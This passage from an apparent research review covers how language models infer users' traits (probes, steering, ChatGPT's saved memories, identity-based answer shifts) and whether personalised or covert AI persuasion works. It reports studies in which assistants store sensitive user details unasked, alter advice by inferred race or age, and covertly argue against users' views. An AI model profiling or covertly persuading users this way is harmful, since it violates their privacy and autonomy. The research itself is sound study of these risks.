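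How far this could go depends on how different the groups are. If a sample has equal numbers of men and women, and their averages on a trait differ by d standard deviations, a guess based only on gender correlates with the trait at

r = d / √(d² + 4)

| Gap between men and women | r from gender alone |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | .07 |
| 0.24 | .12 |
| 0.50 | .24 |
| 0.98 | .44 |

In the English-language Facebook data, women rated themselves only about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men. Gender can't be the main reason for the .44 correlation from the chatbot that secretly assessed people, because that would require a gap of nearly one standard deviation. But a gap of 0.24 would explain the .12 correlation from ordinary requests to an assistant, and age and occupation could add to the effect of gender.

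The way to test the explanation is to ask whether the model's score still helps once the demographics are known. A researcher can predict the trait from age and gender, add the model's score, and see whether predictions for new people improve. A partial correlation does much the same job. For a trait t, a model's score s and gender g, it is

r(t, s, holding g constant) = (r_ts − r_tg × r_sg) / √((1 − r_tg²)(1 − r_sg²))

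Suppose the score correlates with the trait at .20 and gender correlates with the trait at .24. If the score is mostly a guess about gender and correlates with gender at .80, its partial correlation with the trait, controlling for gender, is .01, so the score adds almost nothing to what gender already predicts. If the score correlates with gender at only .20, the partial correlation is .16, and most of the original accuracy remains.

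Marengo and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the scores reflect more than demographics, because all their correlations control for sex and age. Guessing those two attributes therefore can't explain the remaining agreement with self-reports, which is small (at most .23), or the stability from year to year. However, they don't report the correlations without the controls, so we can't tell how much sex and age had contributed. They also recorded education but didn't control for it. Nearly three quarters of their participants were between 18 and 25, so age could hardly have helped predict the traits even without the control.

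GPT-4's scores for the English-speaking Facebook users exaggerated the gap in agreeableness between men and women, but removing the gender gap from the scores hardly changed their accuracy. Models therefore seem to use stereotypes, at least about gender, but also to detect something about the individual. Nobody appears to have run the same test on ordinary chatbot conversations, where the correlations are low enough that demographics could explain most of them.

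### When the questionnaire may be wrong

All of this treats people's own answers as the truth, but people can be wrong about themselves. Comparing the scores with other evidence, such as friends' ratings or behaviour, would address this.

Park and colleagues had friends' ratings for 745 users, and the trained model's scores correlated with those ratings at .24. The model's scores correlated with self-reports at .39, and the friends' ratings did so at .32. If the model's scores and the friends' ratings had nothing in common except what people reported about themselves, they would be expected to correlate at .39 × .32 = .12, half the actual figure. The model's scores also still predicted self-reports after Park and colleagues controlled for the friends' ratings.

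So the model and the friends probably shared some information that the questionnaire missed, either because people don't see themselves clearly or because the questionnaire is noisy. They could also have made the same mistakes.

Evidence from behaviour is harder to dismiss, but the results are weaker. Fan and colleagues obtained 407 students' grades from the university and had other students rate how well those 407 had adjusted to college. The chatbot scores were only weakly related to these outcomes. In some analyses they still improved on predictions from the questionnaire, which also predicts grades imperfectly, and Sylvara and colleagues note that they helped predict academic performance even after accounting for an admissions test. But a cumulative grade average can include grades from before the interview, so these results don't necessarily show that the scores predict later behaviour.

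*Beyond Scales and Essays* found that chatbot scores improved predictions of people's health and job performance, and Sylvara and colleagues found the same for helpful behaviour at work. However, people rated their own health and job performance, so those measures don't avoid the problem with self-reports. Scores from video diaries predicted whether people had sought mental health treatment, but people may have mentioned the treatment in their diaries.

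*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* reports the least encouraging result. Among 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro, the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. They were less affected than questionnaire scores by people's wish to look good, which is the main complaint about questionnaires in hiring. A study of 159 people could easily have missed a weak relationship, but an employer would need a stronger one to justify using the scores.

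## What assistants represent and store about their users

In nearly every study so far, a researcher asked a model to guess something about a person. People who use a chatbot rarely ask it to do that, so the accuracy of these guesses is only indirect evidence about ordinary chats. Someone who worries that an assistant is "profiling" them could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

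| Claim | What it would look like | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can infer a trait | Asked for the user's age, it answers "about 30" | Guesses compared with users' own answers |
| It represents the trait unasked | While it helps with a recipe, its internal activity depends on the user's age | Recordings of that activity, tested on new users |
| The assistant stores the trait | A saved note gives the user's age, and next month's chats can draw on it | The saved notes |
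| The trait changes its answers | Two users of different ages ask for a film and get different lists | Chats that match except for hints about age |

One claim can be true without the others. An assistant can store "User is vegetarian" because the user said so, without inferring anything. A model can also guess ages well when asked and still recommend the same films to everyone.

### How a linear probe works

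A language model turns each word of a chat into a long list of numbers, which each of its layers recalculates. If these numbers, the model's internal activity, differ systematically between younger and older users, the model has a latent user model, meaning that it carries information about its users, in this case their age, even when nobody has asked for it.

The usual tool for finding one is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity. To build a probe for gender, researchers collect chats from people whose gender they know. They run the model on each chat and save the numbers from one layer, usually at the last word. Then they fit a logistic regression, the method Kosinski and colleagues used to predict gender from likes:

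chance of "female" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of saved numbers, w is a list of weights, one for each number, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Finally, the researchers test the probe on chats from people whose data wasn't used to fit it.

Suppose a layer produced just two numbers, 2 and 1, for one chat. With weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a 73% chance of "female". Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

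Researchers can also add the weights to the model's activity, which is called steering. This changes 2 and 1 into 3.5 and 0 and raises the probe's output to 99%. Researchers can then let the model continue the chat from the altered numbers and see whether its replies change too.

### The user dashboard

The best-known probes of this kind come from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. The study probed Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using synthetic chats in which language models played users with known attributes. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time.

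Chen and colleagues displayed the readings on a dashboard beside the chat, where people could change them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) explains that the steering added a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations at several layers, which shifted its representation of the user towards the chosen group. The paper also cites the dashboard study as evidence that users assumed to be men got longer and more detailed answers than users assumed to be women.

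The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave the same synthetic conversations to a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, without access to the model's activity. It scored 92 to 98%, and all the published readings fell within its margin of error. The separate probes used for steering scored lower than this classifier.

Garg proposes judging any probe by how far it gets from this floor towards the best possible score, the ceiling:

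share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Other probes do well on this measure. One, trained on comparisons of numbers to detect whether a statement is true, scored .97 on Spanish translations. A text classifier trained on the same comparisons scored .49, about chance. The maximum score is 1, so the probe recovered (.97 − .49) / (1 − .49) = 94% of what the text classifier missed. For user attributes, a probe had little room to improve on the text classifier, because the role-played users' messages contained so many clues.

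So a probe that classifies a user as older may only be detecting that the chat mentions a pension. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a latent user model. To detect one, researchers need chats whose wording reveals less about the user, or a probe that can't have learned such clues.

### Hints about identity in newer models

Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes of that second kind. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them with Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the probes only on opening messages in which users either named their group or revealed nothing about it. They then applied the probes to chats whose users mentioned only foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes associate with a group. The training messages contained no such clues, so the probes could not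 have learned from them to associate miso soup, for example, with a group.

The probe for Gemma classified users as Asian 7.4% of the time in neutral chats and 98.8% of the time when the chats contained stereotypically Asian interests. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Even when users stated their gender, Llama's probe misidentified it up to 38.6% of the time if they then discussed interests associated with another gender.

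When asked questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking an assistant what it has inferred about you is therefore a poor way to find out. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a decoder trained to read a model's internal activity revealed more about how the model represented the user than direct questions did.

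The readings call for caution for two reasons. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the words "I think the race of this user is" (or another attribute) before each reading, so the model was partly prompted. In neutral chats, the probes for Llama and Gemma also drifted towards reading the user as a child, an odd error that suggests some of the other readings may be unreliable too.

### Probes on real conversations

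Real users rarely mention six stereotypical hobbies in a row. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from two collections whose participants reported their own demographics. One, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The other has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States.

Probes trained on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 were tested on people who weren't in the training data. In the later layers, the probes usually beat both random guessing and always naming the most common group, but by a small margin. The best macro F1 scores were around .40 with all the groups included and around .70 when a probe chose between two groups of equal size, where guessing would score .50. These models therefore carry some information about who is writing, but far less than the scores from synthetic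 chats suggest.

The researchers also simply asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to guess from single PRISM conversations. These are its micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal the share of correct guesses when each person gets one label:

| | Kimi K2.6 | Commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | .70 | .59 |
| Gender | .59 | .50 |
| Age | .51 | .53 |
| Marital status | .58 | .59 |
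| Religion | .59 | .60 |
| Ethnicity | .68 | .73 |
| Education | .33 | .60 |

Kimi beat the baseline on only two of the seven attributes. In about 60% of the conversations, PRISM participants had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial topic, which should have helped. But Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save computing costs, so Kimi might do better with it on.

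The amount of text probably matters more. Zaman and Garimella's model guessed gender more accurately, but it read entire ChatGPT histories. An assistant that sees only the current chat has much less evidence than one that can consult everything its user has written.

Nobody appears to have published a probe for users' Big Five traits in real conversations. The probes in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) detect the personality a model is acting out rather than the user's. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and they acknowledge that answers from real people would have been better. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) is closer because it uses models' internal activity to represent the people who wrote a text and tests those representations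 on psychological tasks. However, it does not record an assistant's internal activity during a chat and compare the readings with the user's questionnaire scores.

Probing a model for its users' personality traits would probably give modest results, because ordinary requests to an assistant seem to reveal little about personality. A probe can sometimes find more than the model's answers show, but it is still limited to the evidence in the users' messages.

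### What ChatGPT saved

A latent representation of the user exists only while the language model is processing a chat. The notes an assistant stores are easier to study, because they are in plain language and users can download them.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT histories from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. They found 2,050 entries from "bio", the tool ChatGPT used to save memories, in the histories of 65 of them.

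ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers found 84 requests by searching the preceding messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save". The search may have missed some requests, because the terms listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But the share saved without a request was nearly the same among the 7,051 memory updates in the histories that Zaman and Hoque collected.

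Zaman and Hoque call this a striking discrepancy with OpenAI's help page, which told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". But Dash and colleagues point out that the page also said ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Users could also review and delete the entries. OpenAI therefore disclosed the unrequested saving, though people who read only the first statement could easily have misunderstood.

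The second headline figure is that 52% of the entries contained psychological information. This does not mean that half of them described someone's personality. GPT-4o sorted the entries into seven kinds of mental state, and an entry could belong to more than one:

| Kind of mental state | Share of the psychological entries |
|---|---|
| Desires, including preferences and goals | 73% |
| Intentions | 16% |
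| Emotions | 14% |
| Beliefs | 11% |
| Knowledge | 7% |
| Perceptions | 7% |
| Understanding of non-literal language | 2% |

None of these is a trait. The examples include a user who hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and another who compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Desires appeared in about 38% of all entries, which makes sense for a tool meant to save people from repeating what they want.

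Some entries come close to describing a trait, such as one recording a user's "fear of failure" over career decisions. Dash and colleagues argue that lasting goals and values reveal more about who a person is than broad traits do. Even if they are right, a list of someone's goals is not an estimate of a trait such as conscientiousness.

Most entries also repeated what the user had said. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which counted as weakly supported. Some of the "unsupported" entries may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't access.

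The paper's abstract instead says that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written. But that figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. Common words would match by chance, so the 77% figure is better evidence.

The privacy problem is more serious than the accuracy problem. About 7% of the entries (roughly 144) contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save such details unless asked. The researchers found fewer requests to save information than that in total, so ChatGPT must have saved some of these entries unasked. GPT-4o also labeled which entries were sensitive, and it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data.

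Dash and colleagues suggest rewording requests so that they don't describe the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 requests, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the reworded versions as revealing less about the user than the originals. But the researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT would still save information about the user from the reworded versions. The question about quitting may also still suggest that the user smokes cannabis, since many people who ask it presumably do.

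When the study attracted attention in October 2026, a widely shared post claimed that ChatGPT was writing a psychological profile of every user. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) suggests something similar in its headline, but its text corrects the claim, noting that the percentages describe entries in one data set, not users.

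### How the memory system has changed

The study covers a system that OpenAI has since largely replaced. According to IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, ChatGPT began saving memories in April 2024. A year later, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and selects information about the user. Dreaming at first supplemented the saved memories, but in June 2026 OpenAI made a third version of it the basis of the whole memory system.

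The new system can also revise its stored information over time. Gangwar reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) that the system went first to paying users in the United States and was due to reach free users within weeks.

"Bio" mostly saved details from one message at a time, while dreaming can combine evidence from many chats. A user who never mentions being anxious might still ask about a slightly different symptom every week. A process that summarises months of these chats could produce something much more like a trait than a stored detail such as "User likes Nirvana". Whether it does is unknown, since no published study appears to have examined what the new system stores.

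### Answers that change with implied identity

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes implicit personalisation as a model inferring a user's background from their messages and changing its answers accordingly. Researchers measure the effect by keeping the final question the same and varying only the conversation before it.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested models on real conversations from different groups, followed by questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politics and salaries. Models recommended lower salaries to non-white users, for example, and gave older users more conservative answers. The study mostly reported the direction of these shifts rather than their size.

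Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues repeated the experiment to measure this. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two most different groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations changed the recommended salary far more, by up to $20,000.

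The subject of the earlier conversation mattered more than the user's group. These are the average differences between two users' salary recommendations from Gemma:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Recommended salaries differed by about $1,500 even between users who matched on both topic and group, partly because PRISM has only 22 broad topics. Changing the topic increased that difference by $173 to $184, while changing the group increased it by $3 to $14. The other collection records the exact opening prompt, and a statistical model using its topics, demographics and text features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's recommendations. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for a job.

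The topics people discuss can still disadvantage a group. Younger people talked more about job searches, so they received slightly lower recommendations even if the language model never detected their age. But topics explain only part of the group differences, since adding them to the statistical model reduced the influence of demographics by about 14%.

Stronger cues have larger effects. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had five open models each recommend five films after a short chat. The chats came in matched pairs, one with neutral details and one with cues about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a white user had no significant effect on any.

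On Llama, replacing white cues with Black ones raised the share of films with racial associations by 26 percentage points (about 1.3 films in a list of five) when the user also seemed to be female, and by 10 points (about half a film) when the user seemed to be male. The effect is substantial, but someone who has just discussed Kwanzaa may well want films connected with it, whatever their race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a response to the topic from a response to the user's identity.

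### Whether the representation affects the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. A model might encode that a user is probably a teenager and still explain fractions exactly as it would to an adult. Yan and colleagues found that larger internal differences between matched chats went with larger changes in the film list, with correlations of up to .87. This doesn't show that the internal differences changed the list, because the same cue could have caused both.

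A better test, called causal probing in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), is to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. One way is to add a direction to that activity, as the dashboard did. Neplenbroek and colleagues used this method to steer models towards the group that users had stated, which largely overcame the conflicting stereotypes. As they increased the strength of the steering, the answers eventually broke down into just the name of the group. Adding a direction shows that it can affect answers, but not that it normally does.

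In their other steering experiment, the researchers steered the models towards "no information" when users had stated no group. This should have made stereotyped answers rarer if those answers depended on the pattern the probe detected, but the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had evidently found a pattern that predicted the group but was not the one that controlled the answers.

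Removing a direction is a more direct test of whether the model relies on it. Yan and colleagues averaged the internal differences between matched chats to get a direction v for each attribute, and then altered the activity h:

new h = h − α(v·h)v

When α is 1, this removes exactly the part of the activity that lies along v. On Qwen3-8B, applying it to the race direction cut the share of films with racial associations by 9 to 13 percentage points, about half a film per list. Altering a random direction by the same amount did almost nothing, which is good evidence that the activity along the race direction influences the recommendations. However, those reductions came with α at 5, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong instead of only removing it.

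The method was also hard to direct at a single attribute. It significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 tests across three models, and it left the other attribute's content unchanged in only three of those seven. Still, it usually worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made Mistral's recommendations more stereotyped. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues likewise told models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, but this helped only with political questions.

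Causal tests have also covered more than demographics. Choi and colleagues' decoder predicted how a model would behave after targeted changes to its internal activity. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that changing a model's representation of the user's intent affected whether it refused the same request. An assistant could therefore help one person and refuse another who asks the same question, because of what each had said earlier.

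## Whether knowing a person's traits makes a message more persuasive

Personalised persuasion means fitting a message to the recipient's known or inferred traits. Cambridge Analytica claimed to do this for political campaigns. For it to work on strangers, a message that suits someone's personality has to persuade them better than other messages would, and the guess about their personality has to be accurate enough to pick that message. Researchers can test the first condition separately by measuring personality with a questionnaire, as most of the experiments on personality and persuasion described here did. The best-known field study tested both conditions at once.

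### Ads matched to a single like

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people by their likes. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data to find likes shared by people whose average score on a trait was unusually high or low. They put people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" in the introverted audience and people who liked "Making People Laugh" in the extraverted one.

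The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Each audience saw ads written for introverts or ads written for extraverts. The second campaign advertised a crossword app in the same way, using openness instead of extraversion. These are the purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts:

| Audience | Product | Matching ads | Opposite ads |
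|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Beauty retailer | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted | Beauty retailer | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness | Crossword app | 956 | 415 |
| High openness | Crossword app | 478 | 537 |

Averaged over both audiences, people who saw matching ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy from the retailer and 1.31 times as likely to install the app as people who saw opposite ones. For the retailer, this was only about five extra purchases per 100,000 people, based on 238 purchases after matching ads and 152 after opposite ones. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked on the retailer's ads.

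Matching also worked much better for some groups than for others, which the averages don't show. Introverts were almost twice as likely to buy after a matching ad, but the difference among extraverts was small and could have been due to chance. Matching worked very well for people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after the matching ad, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

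In the third campaign, the researchers advertised a bubble-shooting game to fans of similar games, who were rather introverted on average. A calm ad ("Phew! Hard day?") led to 15% more installs per person reached than the company's usual ad ("Ready? FIRE!"). This campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the calm ad may have been better regardless of personality, though Matz and colleagues report further evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

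All three campaigns relied on a crude inference of traits, placing each person in an audience based on one like. Matz and colleagues argue that their results are therefore a conservative estimate, because a prediction from someone's full history would be more accurate. That follows if the ads worked by matching personality, but a like also reflects a person's interests and social group. An ad that appeals to Stargate fans may suit their tastes more than their introversion. The results held after the researchers controlled for age, so age alone doesn't explain them, but interests or social group still could.

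### Who Facebook showed the ads to

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign ads to people at random, so the groups differ only in what they saw. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses an audience, and the company's software then selects which members see the ad, favouring those it predicts will respond. Eckles and colleagues pointed out that this selection could have distorted the comparison between matching and opposite ads.

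Suppose that one introvert in ten is a keen shopper, and that keen shoppers buy at a rate of 50 per 100,000 whichever ad they see, while everyone else buys at a rate of 5 per 100,000. An ad shown to a random sample of introverts would produce 9.5 purchases per 100,000. If the software showed a second ad to a group with twice the proportion of keen shoppers, that ad would produce 14. The second ad would appear 47% more effective, even though neither ad persuaded anyone.

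Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, in *Reply to Eckles et al*, agreed that such software can threaten the validity of field studies but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. They have a point. In the first campaign, each kind of ad did better with its own audience, whereas an ad that was better overall, or that reached keener shoppers in both audiences, would have done better with introverts and extraverts alike. The software could have produced this pattern without any persuasion only if it found better prospects for the introverted ads among introverts and for the extraverted ads among extraverts. That is possible, since it can learn separately who responds to each ad.

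The published counts don't show whether the matching and opposite ads reached similar people. In the second campaign, the matching ad reached 18,210 people low in openness and the opposite ad reached 8,926, so Facebook didn't divide that audience evenly. In the first campaign, the two kinds of ad reached almost the same number of introverts, but the two groups may still have differed in other ways.

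The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) supports the general criticism. It describes research showing that platforms' comparisons between ads don't support causal conclusions the way randomised experiments do. It still recommends the comparisons to advertisers who only want to predict which ad will perform best on the same platform with the same settings. The 2017 results can similarly be read as fairly good evidence that a matched campaign sold more, but weaker evidence that matching the message to personality was the reason.

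Sharp and colleagues went further and suggested that the findings refuted psychological targeting. In *Reply to Sharp et al.*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this and described the effects as robust.

### Ads written by a language model

A company that wanted a different ad for every personality used to need people to write them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, to test whether GPT-3 and ChatGPT could write them instead. The prompts were as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet".

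In the first three studies, participants saw pairs of ads for the same product, written for opposite ends of a trait, and marked on a scale which ad was more effective. They also took a 30-item version of the BFI-2, so the researchers had questionnaire scores and didn't need to infer anything. The table shows how far people's preferences moved towards the matching ad, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of the trait:

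| | iPhone, 120 people | iPhone, 471 people | Sneakers, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .36 | .16 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .20 | .08 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .29 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | -.17 | .00 | .00 |

Extraverts preferred ads written for extraverts, and open people preferred ads written for open people. The effects were much smaller in the larger iPhone sample than in the first sample, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study. Matching ads to people's agreeableness never worked. The researchers left out neuroticism because they expected everybody to prefer an ad written for emotionally stable people.

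In the larger iPhone study, telling some participants beforehand that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no detectable difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports the same result for political ads matched to openness, so labeling such ads may not protect people much.

Seeing two opposite ads side by side makes the contrast between them obvious, but people rarely see ads that way. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad, written for either extraverts or introverts. Matching the ad to the person's extraversion still raised their ratings of it (coefficient .25), but had almost no effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone (.04, 95% confidence interval -.19 to .27).

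Only the last of the seven studies included generic ads for comparison. The researchers invited back 297 people whose questionnaire scores they already had. They had ChatGPT write ads tailored to whichever of three traits was most extreme for each person, then showed the person both these and the generic ads. People rated the personalised ad for a weekend in Rome 0.24 points higher on a 7-point scale and said they would spend $58 more. If the differences between the two ratings follow a bell curve, about 56% of people preferred the personalised ad. For sneakers, the rating gap was 0.11 points and could have been chance.

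Of the 33 effects that Matz and colleagues tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. This is reasonable evidence that a language model can write an ad that appeals more to one personality than another. It is much weaker evidence that such ads change behaviour, because participants did not actually buy the phones or holidays advertised.

Political ads showed smaller effects. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, asked people in Britain to rate how persuasive they found ten ads, and measured their openness with twelve BFI-2 items. A language model had scored each ad for how much it should appeal to open people. The distance between the two standardised scores measured the mismatch:

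mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness|

With real Facebook ads, each extra point of mismatch lowered the rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, by .07 among 440 people and by .08 among about 800. When GPT-3 rewrote the ads to suit high or low openness, each point lowered the rating by .01, which was not quite significant. When ChatGPT rewrote them, the drop was .03. About 800 people took part in each test of the rewritten ads.

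Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They estimate that removing the typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rises above the middle of the scale. This isn't an estimate of votes, because people can find an ad persuasive without changing how they vote. Simchon and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests, which found an average effect of r = .17 for matching messages to people's characteristics. Support for matching therefore extends well beyond these few studies, though the pooled tests cover many kinds of matching besides personality.

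### What a matched message has to beat

Other researchers have found little benefit from targeting with language models. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built an application that put people's self-reported demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompts. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message on one of four political issues. The experiment had 8,587 participants, far more than the seven ChatGPT ad studies combined.

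GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but giving the model personal details made little difference. According to the University of Oxford (2024), Margetts said the result challenged technology leaders' grand claims about targeting and highlighted how persuasive GPT's single "best message" was. The university also reports that this may be because even the leading models of the time couldn't always reproduce the opinions of narrowly defined groups. If a model misjudges what religious conservatives in their sixties think, for example, it will tailor its message to views they don't hold.

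The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Most of the personality studies compared a matched message with a mismatched one. Hackenburg and Margetts compared a targeted message with a good general one, which is harder to beat. Suppose a general ad scores 60 with everybody, while an ad written for extraverts scores 58 with extraverts and 48 with introverts. Matching adds 10 points, but the advertiser should still run the general ad. The Rome study shows that a personalised ad can beat a generic one, but the sneaker result shows that the advantage isn't always clear.

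The studies also measured different outcomes, and rating an ad as persuasive is easier than changing your mind about a policy. GPT-4 received only demographic and political details, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether personality scores would have helped.

The value of targeting also depends on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues. Randomly chosen and optimised messages both changed opinions about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but an opinion on immigration changed clearly only with targeted messages. If one argument works best for almost everyone, knowing more about the recipient can't improve the choice of message.

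Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 debated more persuasively when it was given personal data about its opponent. This is the clearest result in favour of personalisation by a chatbot. Because GPT-4 didn't have to infer the data, the experiment provides little evidence of how persuasive a chatbot could be by guessing. A model in a debate can also use such facts in several replies and see how the person reacts, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages.

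In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared personalisation with other ways to make a model more persuasive. Each participant had one short text conversation with a model, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Personalisation increased persuasion less than further training for persuasion or a good choice of strategy did, and the best strategy was to supply a lot of information. So personal data may well make a chatbot more persuasive, as in Salvi and colleagues' debates, while still being one of the weaker ways to do so.

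### Large effects without personal data

Two experiments from 2026 that are sometimes relevant to fears about personalised persuasion did not vary personalisation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a model or a person. The four studies covered 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, including some about donating to charity.

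In the first two studies, the models changed people's agreement by about 14 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In a later study, they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the studies varied what the models knew about the person, so the results can't show whether personal data would have made the models more persuasive.

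In the policy studies, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade by providing information. With this one general strategy, the models were significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. When a strategy works on so many kinds of people, targeting has less room to improve on it, though the models could still adapt to each person during the conversation.

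Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez and colleagues studied something closer to what people worry about, a familiar assistant that quietly influences its users. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot inside a survey.

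Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Participants who already used another AI had been asked to bring over a document describing their preferences, so the platform could personalise its replies. This happened before the researchers divided people into groups, and it applied to every group. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant people had used for months, with access to some users' preferences, had little influence when it could only mention the subject in passing, but it doesn't show that personalisation fails.

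Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for people who were never exposed to the assigned argument. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income itself, compared with 212 in the open group.

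### What wrong guesses cost

Nearly all the experiments that found a benefit from matching messages to traits used questionnaire answers or other supplied data. Someone who has to infer the trait will sometimes send the wrong message, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the benefit.

Suppose a trait divides the population into two equal halves, and a persuader has one message for each. Compared with a neutral message, the right one adds d to the persuasive effect and the wrong one subtracts d. With perfect knowledge, the persuader gains d from everyone. If the persuader picks the correct half with probability p, the average gain is

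p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

For bell-curve scores that correlate at r, p is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, as before, which gives

share of the gain kept = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

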